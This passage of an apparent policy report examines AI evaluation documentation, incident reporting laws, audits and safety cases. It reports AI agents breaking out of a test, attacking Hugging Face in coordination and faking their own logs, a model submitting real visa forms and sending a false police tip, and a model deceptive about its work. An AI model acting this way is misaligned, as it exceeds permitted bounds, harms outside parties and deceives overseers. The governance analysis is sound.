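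Only one party reported results for 98.2% of pairs, so there is almost never a second measurement to compare with the first. That party is often someone other than the developer. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety benchmarks, but for 15.1% of those that test agents, which an official dealing with the warehouse case would probably look at first.

About 900 pairs have more than one reporting party, and 7.2% of these show a gap above the threshold. This is far below the 51.9% from the same data, probably because most of the 900 pairs have no scores on a shared metric for the software to compare. A critic of the industry could truthfully say that evaluators disagree in half of cases, and a vendor could truthfully say 7%. Some of the disagreements may come from the software's errors in matching benchmark names.

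### What "completeness" becomes in the policymakers' guide

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* translates each signal into a governance question. For completeness, the question is "Were the relevant risk areas evaluated at all?" The question is important, but the completeness score can't be used to answer it. The formula counts filled-in fields about a benchmark and doesn't include the model, so every model tested on that benchmark gets the same score for it. A model's own completeness figure is only the average of these scores over the benchmarks it has been tested on.

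Suppose a procurement officer is choosing between two models for a benefits chatbot. In this invented example, the platform holds ten benchmarks for each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with results | Ten on maths and coding | Five on safety and five on general knowledge |
| Documentation fields filled | 26 of 28 for each benchmark | 3 of 28 for each benchmark |
| Completeness | 93% | 11% |
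| Safety benchmarks | None | Five |

An officer who relied on the guide's question would conclude that evaluators had covered nearly all the relevant risks for model A and almost none for model B. In fact, only model B has any safety results. (They may be bad results, but the officer can at least read them.)

The EvalEval Coalition's guide for the general public compares a model's score to a student's exam result. In those terms, completeness measures how thoroughly someone has described the exam paper, but the policymakers' guide wrongly presents it as a measure of which subjects the student sat. The same mistake appears in *Quickstart*, which describes low completeness as a sign that whole categories such as safety may be missing, and in the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers*, which defines completeness as coverage across capability, robustness, safety and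 fairness.

Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could engage in "safetywashing" by presenting a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. Partly for this reason, the platform has no pass marks or letter grades, but they accept that they can't fully prevent this misreading. The policymakers' guide makes this misreading more likely because it encourages officials to treat good paperwork as evidence that someone tested for danger.

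An official who follows the guide's step-by-step instructions will do better than one who reads only its table of signals, because the steps lead to a separate section of each model's page that lists the categories of benchmark with reported results. But those categories have weaknesses. Reuel and colleagues had a language model assign them from the benchmarks' names alone, then reviewed its 635 choices and changed 17. The model had put JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade other models' answers, under law. The paper's 18 categories include safety and robustness but not fairness, yet one statement the guide offers officials is that a model has no reported fairness evaluations.

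The guide limits such statements to results "in the corpus", meaning the platform's collection. An official would need to keep those words, because the collection holds only what people have contributed or the software has gathered. A developer's system card may describe safety tests that never reached it.

The site also puts a badge marked DOCUMENTED at the top of each model's page. For Claude Opus 4.7, it read 36%, or 14 of 39 results. *Quickstart* explains that the badge counts scores whose setup others could repeat and does not measure completeness. But the EvalEval Coalition suggests that policymakers describe the figure as the share of results that are "fully documented". By the paper's definition, an ordinary test result counts once its record includes a temperature and a length limit, even if nothing explains what the test measured. It would be safer to write that the record includes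 the basic settings for 14 of the model's 39 results, and that outsiders reported 27 of the 39.

### Figures after a change of definition

The platform's home page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, has since shown that 78% of results leave out at least one required setting, compared with 96.5% in the paper, and that 21% diverge between parties, compared with 51.9%. A legislator could easily take this as evidence that the industry has improved, because the share of results with every required setting appears to have risen about sixfold, from 3.5% to 22%.

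At least part of that rise comes from a new definition. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, the software now checks for up to eight items, including the test software's version and the number of attempts, but still not the prompt. The new check isn't necessarily stricter, because any one of several fields can satisfy an item and the software skips items that don't apply. For example, a record without a temperature can now pass the check on word choice if it gives another setting that controls the same thing. The collection has also grown to 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark, split and metric. Without a count of the old results under the new definition, nobody can tell how much reporting has improved.

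Other pages on the site have not been updated. The guides for policymakers and researchers still give the share of scores with complete setup documentation as about 3%, and EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* still gives developers the old list of settings. The coalition sensibly advises readers to cite the date of the snapshot they used, but readers would also need to cite the definition. The project's own rules require a new version number and at least 90 days of support for both versions whenever a signal changes its meaning. If the home page showed both figures during that time, an official could see the effect of the change.

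### Did anyone test it on officials?

Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people recruited through their own networks. Five had policy roles, but three of them run evaluations at government agencies or lead a team that does. The other two were an assistant to a European politician and the head of policy at a non-profit. The mode meant for readers without technical training is therefore based mainly on the views of people who know the field well.

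The participants liked the tool. One government evaluator called it better than the other means of reviewing results, and the head of policy said the time it saves is "huge". But the interviewers asked only for opinions, such as whether the tool met the person's needs on a scale of one to ten and whether anything seemed unclear, and no question had a right answer. Someone who mistook completeness for coverage of risks would have found nothing unclear and might have given the tool a ten. The paper leaves systematic usability testing for later work. Even in a small trial, researchers could show officials a model with 93% completeness and ask whether anyone had tested it for safety.

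*AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024) proposed instead giving policymakers a separate, short document about each model in plain language, which could also help them explain the technology to their constituents. The card's author could decide what matters for a particular decision and explain it in context, which an automatic display can't easily do. But somebody would have to write and update a card for every model, and the card could stop matching the technical record without anyone noticing. Reader modes avoid that work because software generates both versions from the same data, but one badly worded template has a much wider effect than one badly written card. By the paper's count, the inaccurate sentence about prompting would apply to 48,698 of the 50,461 combinations in the audit.

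## What should an AI incident report tell the official who receives it?

An incident report often reaches an official before anyone fully understands what happened, and it may call for a decision the same day. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. California and the European Union (EU) already require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents, and New York will from January 2027. Yet according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned about the summer 2026 break-ins by AI agents from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies attacked, rather than through mandatory reporting.

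### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
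4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading control.

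In the warehouse example, the worker's injury makes the first break-out reportable. Engineers confirmed nine similar sessions, but those would not be reportable unless someone was injured in them too. The official would hear about them only if the company chose to mention them.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use essentially the same definition but allow only 72 hours to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). New York's law also creates DIGIT, an agency that will monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). In the EU, the AI Act requires developers to report incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines and lists what reports should contain.

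| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or certain deception by a model | Essentially the same | Act: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Code: also serious cybersecurity breaches |
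| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for 24-hour reports | DIGIT | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
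| Required contents | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use | Date, why the event qualifies, and a short plain statement | Code: dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the developer's response, and what it recommends the authorities do |
| What the recipient may do next | Review the report and pass it to other parts of government | Monitor incidents and enforce the law | Request documents, evaluate the model and impose fines |

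California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so monitoring that takes two months to detect an incident can delay the report by two months without the developer breaking the law. An urgent report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, so the emergency office might not hear about an urgent incident until days after another agency has begun to respond.

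First reports are usually incomplete. A developer in California may file an amended report but doesn't have to. Under the EU's Code, signatories update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days.

California's emergency office must review every report from a developer, but SB 53 gives it no power to make the developer answer follow-up questions. If a developer fails to report, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

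The term "critical safety incident" also has two meanings within SB 53. Under the law's whistleblower protections, a theft of model weights can qualify if it causes only property damage, but the reporting rules require a death or injury. A company's safety staff and its lawyers could use the same term for different events.

From January 2027, the emergency office must also give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised totals. If no company reports anything that meets the threshold, the total will be zero, which a legislator could easily misread as a year without serious incidents.

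### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a closed test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that SB 53 isn't intended to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

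Three of the four definitions clearly don't fit, because the attack caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is less clear, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring. The law excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills. Mission Local's summary, that the law covers incidents outside an evaluation, makes the exclusion sound broader than it is.

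The remaining question is whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer judges this first. If it decides the answer is no, the emergency office receives nothing and can't check the reasoning.

In late August, about six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the findings of an outside investigation. An official could learn from OpenAI's report what its staff saw and when, including the June alert, but the report is the company's account of its own conduct. The outside investigation is more useful for learning what the agents did. Around 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

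OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They studied only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Officials would therefore get an independent answer about whether AI agents can organise an attack together, but would have to rely mostly on OpenAI to judge whether the company acted reasonably.

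Officials who read only news summaries would have missed other details. Mission Local wrote that the agents were essentially trying to steal the answers to a test, while METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how it was scored. The difference matters little to Hugging Face, but it could matter a great deal to someone designing the next test.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta note that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. GovAI adds that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Still, the AI Office could check the disclosure for gaps and had the power to follow up.

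California had to use other laws to get information. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. His office said OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the office and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

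Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "incident". Eighty break-ins at other companies would be far more alarming than 80 attempts that a filter blocked.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident that is easy to understand without technical training. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

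UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. These dates are more useful to an official than the total, which could be one incident, two or 20 depending on how the official counts. If someone had noticed and reported the single application in May, Anthropic might have fixed the test before August. California's law would not have required that report, because the application injured nobody.

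Anthropic itself told the government about the applications, but in its public account of this and other incidents, it didn't name the systems involved. There may have been good security reasons for that, but an official at another agency couldn't have told from the account whether to check their own online forms.

Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. If California's deadline had applied, Anthropic would probably have met it, because the 15 days would have started in late September.

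Other companies were also slow to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

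New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped in any of these cases if the events fell outside its definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met the states' threshold.

### The federal process

Days after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump set up on 4 October, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. The task force called this a national security duty, but UA.News notes that the report of its statement did not mention sanctions or any way of monitoring compliance.

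The task force then assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government, Hoefer explains. The task force is also considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president.

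SB 53 allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of the state's reporting requirements if it finds the federal standards at least substantially equivalent. A federal form could therefore replace California's.

The federal government had no common definition of an AI incident until 16 October, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A control near-miss is an event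 that falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the critical qualifier, because it distinguishes an agent that departed from its task from one that an attacker tricked. After an attack, the official may need to warn other organisations about the attacker. If nobody directed the agent, the official should probably warn everyone who uses the same model.

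*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead defines incidents by their effects, including events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have caused it. The table below applies the three definitions to two real events and two invented ones.

| Event | SB 53 | Effects-based definition | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to state officials | Incident, with harm | Control incident |
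| A model files 20 visa applications | Not reportable | Incident, probably a near miss | Control incident, if the actions were "significant" |
| A filter stops an agent as it tries to reach a live government form | Not reportable | Incident, as a near miss | Near-miss |
| An attacker tricks an agent into stealing 100 people's records | Not reportable | Incident, with harm | Not primarily a control incident |

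This table contains zero incidents under SB 53's definition, four under the effects-based definition and two under the federal one. An official who compares totals from different sources would first need to know which definition each source used.

The federal practices also ask organisations to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, on top of any legal duties, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They ask organisations to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, and to score the severity of incidents. The agencies leave a common severity score to future work, so companies may rate similar incidents differently.

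The practices include coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a way to report problems. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. The delays in Philadelphia and Australia came before the guidance, but they give the concern some support because companies can ignore voluntary practices.

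### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI recommends seven changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules. Some of the cases in the right-hand column became known only after GovAI published its brief.

| Recommendation | A case that supports it |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | A model filed one harmless visa application in May and 19 more in August. |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. |
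| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose which 18 days the outside investigators could study. |
| Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something | Philadelphia police received a false tip in July and heard from Anthropic about it in October. |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs. |
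| Pilot safe harbour arrangements (legal protection for companies that report early and candidly) | OpenAI published a detailed report in August, and California sued it in November. |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed break-ins by their own models. |

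OpenAI has asked for a narrower change to SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not the visa applications or the police tip, because the models used a public form in one case and sent an ordinary tip in the other.

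### The case against wider reporting

A lower threshold would bring in many trivial reports along with the important ones. Suppose ten developers each report 200 incidents and near misses a month. If an analyst needs two hours to read each report, the office needs 4,000 hours a month, or 25 full-time staff. If it has only three analysts, most reports will go unread, and a serious one could easily be among them.

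The format of the reports greatly affects this calculation. If a few standard fields let staff sort each report in five minutes, sorting all 2,000 would take 167 hours. Reading the most worrying 5% in full would take another 200 hours, and three people could do both. They would occasionally put a serious report in the wrong pile, so someone should also read a random sample of the rest. Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the design choices California faces as it starts to implement SB 53.

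Reporting also takes companies time, and those that report least may look safest. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that lowers the cost of doing it. They also want more of the organisations that supply and use AI to report. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't observe what goes wrong when other people run the model on their own machines. Collecting reports from more organisations would give a more complete account of incidents, but it would also increase the volume of reports.

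Confidentiality may be a harder problem than volume. Hoefer points out that a candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but the emergency office may pass them to other state agencies, and the law doesn't explicitly bar those agencies from using them against the company. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may well be justified, but other developers will have noticed that it followed an unusually detailed public report.

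A safe harbour could reduce this fear, but if it covered the harm itself, a company could injure someone, report it promptly and escape the consequences. A narrower one that only stopped the state from using the report as evidence would still let the state prove its case from other records. The federal task force has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website.

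These objections apply more to a single low threshold with a single deadline than to collecting near misses at all. Developers could report serious incidents within a day or two and send near misses once a month in a standard table. Waiting a few weeks for most near misses would do the office little harm, because they are mainly useful for showing patterns. A near miss that could happen again at any moment should be reported as quickly as a serious incident. California may soon have to settle such details, because the recommendations Governor Newsom released in November would expand incident reporting.

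### Singapore's proposed pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an AI incident reporting pilot at an online meeting of world leaders on 28 October, according to the Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Interested countries and other parties would agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely before considering a wider framework. Wong compared this to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents.

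Wong also pointed out that information about the safety of the most advanced models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. Existing AI rules might not require a benefits agency to report that its chatbot revealed one applicant's details to another, but an agency abroad with the same chatbot would want to know.

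Common categories would make it possible to add up reports from different countries, but they don't explain why something happened. The OECD already sorts AI incidents and hazards into 14 groups. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, said that counts in some groups rise before elections. But he complained that current systems have "no notion of causality", according to Business Standard (2026). At the same event, Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, called for standard definitions and for reports with technical facts relevant to decisions.

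### The fields that triage needs

The fields below would let an official without technical training triage reports, which means sorting them by urgency and deciding who handles each one. Each field responds to a problem in one of the cases above. The EU's Code already covers several of these fields, while California's four cover few.

| Field | The problem it responds to |
|---|---|
| Is it still happening, and what has the developer stopped? | The visa applications resumed three months after the first one. |
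| When did it happen, when did the developer notice, and when did it report? | The false tip to Philadelphia police went unnoticed for about two months, which a single date would hide. |
| Who outside the company did it affect, and which named person there knows? | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach through a public inbox. |
| What was the system's task, and what did it do instead? | The visa case makes sense only to a reader who knows that the model was supposed to use a practice form. |
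| Did the operator, an attacker or nobody direct the action? | The visa model acted without instructions, so a search for a hacker would have wasted time. |
| What harm has it caused, and what could a repeat cause? | SB 53 turns mostly on actual harm, so the Hugging Face attack produced no mandatory report. |
| How many similar cases are there, by what definition, and out of how many checked? | Bonta's "80 known incidents" could mean many different things. |
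| Which records exist, and could the system have altered them? | OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs. |
| What has nobody examined yet, and who decided that? | The outside investigators left out OpenAI's safeguards at its request. |
| When will the next update come? | OpenAI waited to finish its investigation before telling Australia anything. |

"Not yet known" should be an acceptable answer in every field. Otherwise a company has a reason to delay the report until it can fill them all in, as OpenAI did in Australia. An official can also treat an unknown as a reason for urgency. If the developer doesn't know whether the agent is still active, for instance, the official should handle that report first.

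Each field should also be useful to someone who can act on it. The second row lets a regulator see whether a company's monitoring is too slow, though it is of little use to an emergency office once the event is over. The eighth row is mostly for investigators, who may need to order the company to preserve its records before it deletes them.

In the warehouse case, the official would read in the report on Monday: "212 sessions were flagged. We have checked nine and confirmed all nine. We have not yet established whether any agent is still active. We will send the next update on Wednesday." With every checked session confirmed and 203 still unchecked, the official would have good reason to warn other warehouses that day instead of waiting until Friday.

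## What do periodic risk reports and safety cases give regulators?

Regulators also receive risk reports and safety cases when nothing has gone wrong, some on a schedule and others when a developer releases a model. Developers write most of these documents about their own models, so the documents' usefulness to a regulator depends on how much of the content someone outside the company can check.

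### California's "trust but verify" law

SB 53 grew out of a dispute over evidence. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Governor Newsom vetoed a broader earlier bill, objecting to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group, whose final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), built its principles around "trust but verify".

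In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues explain that under SB 53 the state trusts developers, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management, and public bodies then check the evidence they disclose. (Since working on the report, one contributor has joined California's emergency office and another has joined Anthropic, while an adviser has joined OpenAI.)

Under the California Legislature's text, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework on ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside testers, and risks from models the developer uses internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

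Each new or substantially modified model also needs a transparency report by the time of release. Smaller companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and third-party involvement.

The third document is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. The developer sends it to the emergency office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Officials can learn from it about risks from models that the public can't use yet, but the office must restrict it to staff with a specific need to know.

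According to another California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer with weak tests could apparently comply by describing them truthfully. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. "We test every model for cyberattack skills before staff use it" is easy to check and easy to break, unlike "We test models as appropriate". Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide how detailed these frameworks should be.

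An official should also ask which of a company's documents is binding. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws. OpenAI noted that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those laws. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, the state probably couldn't fine OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

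SB 53 gives public bodies few ways to verify what developers report. The attorney general can sue over a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law doesn't give officials routine access to it or let them test a model. An earlier draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't.

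### Tracing a conclusion to a test

SB 53 requires a "short and plain statement" about an incident but does not require one for risk assessments. A system card that contains them can be any length, and its main conclusion can appear on any page. An official has to find the conclusion and the test behind it, then check that the test used the same version of the model under relevant conditions. The official should also note the date of the copy. OpenAI added its caution about the reliability of GPT-6 Astra six days after the release, so copies of the original system card do not include it.

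OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A reader without technical training can connect the decision to two kinds of test, but the quoted account gives no scores, so the reader can't judge how much worse the model was.

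SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish a transparency report on GPT-6.1 Astra, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to others. A regulator might well learn more from tests that stopped a release than from tests a model passed, but California's emergency office would hear about the former only if OpenAI treated them as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

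### Model reports in Europe and audits in Illinois

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice write a Safety and Security Model Report for the EU's AI Office. They must explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. California's transparency reports need only summarize the assessments and their results, so a developer can leave out the reasoning that connects the results to the release decision. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

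Officials in California and the EU also use different terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. A Californian official therefore can't assume that a systemic risk described there meets the state's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, although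 the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, and explains any material deviations. Suppose a developer's framework requires a cyberattack test for every model, and the auditor finds that the developer tested only four of its five models. An official without technical training can understand that finding and act on it. But a developer that gave all five models a very easy test could pass the audit, because the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

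The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The penalty for a violation can reach $3 million, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

| Document | Who writes it | When officials get it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
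| California transparency report | Developer | By the time of release | Whether the tests were good enough |
| California internal-use summary | Developer | Every three months, or on another schedule | What the full assessment contained |
| EU model report | Developer | Around release, with later updates | Whether outsiders would accept the developer's reasoning |
| Illinois audit report | Paid independent auditor | Yearly from 2028, within 30 days of the developer receiving it | Whether the developer's own framework is strict enough |

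A yearly audit can also lag far behind the models. GPT-6.1 Astra was ready for release, and then shelved, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. At that pace, a company could release several models between audits.

### A small safety case

A safety case is meant to supply the reasoning that a list of test results lacks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

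A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Its writer divides large claims into smaller ones until each has its own evidence. In an invented example, a state benefits office wants to put a chatbot on its website. The office's main claim is that the chatbot is safe enough to answer the public's questions about eligibility until 30 June 2027. It supports this with four smaller claims.

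| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Who can check the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer than 2% of its answers are wrong. | Caseworkers read 600 randomly chosen answers and found three wrong. | The 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 1.5%. | A non-technical reviewer can check who chose the answers and when. A statistician should check the interval. |
| 2. A wrong answer can't cost anyone their benefits. | The chatbot can't approve or reject a claim. | A caseworker decides every claim. | A non-technical reviewer |
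| 3. It can't reveal another person's details. | A security firm tried for two weeks to extract records and failed. | The chatbot has no access to the claims database. | A security expert |
| 4. Staff would notice if it got worse. | Caseworkers read 200 random answers a month and switch the chatbot off if six or more are wrong. | A higher error rate would produce more errors in the sample. | A non-technical reviewer can ask to see someone switch it off. A statistician should check the trigger. |

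The second claim is false, and nobody needs technical training to see why. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone they don't qualify, they may never apply, so no caseworker will see their claim. The evidence and the statement that caseworkers decide every claim are both correct, but together they don't support the conclusion. The office could fix this by having the chatbot invite everyone to apply, whether or not they seem to qualify.

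The fourth claim has a weakness that a non-technical reviewer would probably miss. If the error rate rose to 5%, the monthly sample would contain six or more errors about 94% of the time, so staff would notice quickly. But if the rate rose only to 2%, the limit in the first claim, the sample would contain that many in about one month out of five, and staff might take months to notice.

A reviewer also has to combine the claims. If all four must be true and the office is 95% confident in each, its confidence in the main claim could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap. If the doubts are independent, it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten such claims it would be only about 60%, so a longer safety case can look more thorough while supporting its conclusion less well.

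### OpenAI's proposal for training

A developer can also write a safety case before a model is finished. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write one before frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Such training can itself be dangerous because the agents act on computers while they learn. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposed guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

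IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and that each could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also be accountable for the safety case and incident response, and their performance reviews would reflect this. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

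OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. thezvi would welcome the full list of practices but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto and count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if something stopped it.

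OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions. However, everyone with a veto in the September proposal works for the company, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to give the state a safety case before training. A regulator would see one only if the company shared it voluntarily or a new rule required it.

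### Persuasive arguments and confirmation bias

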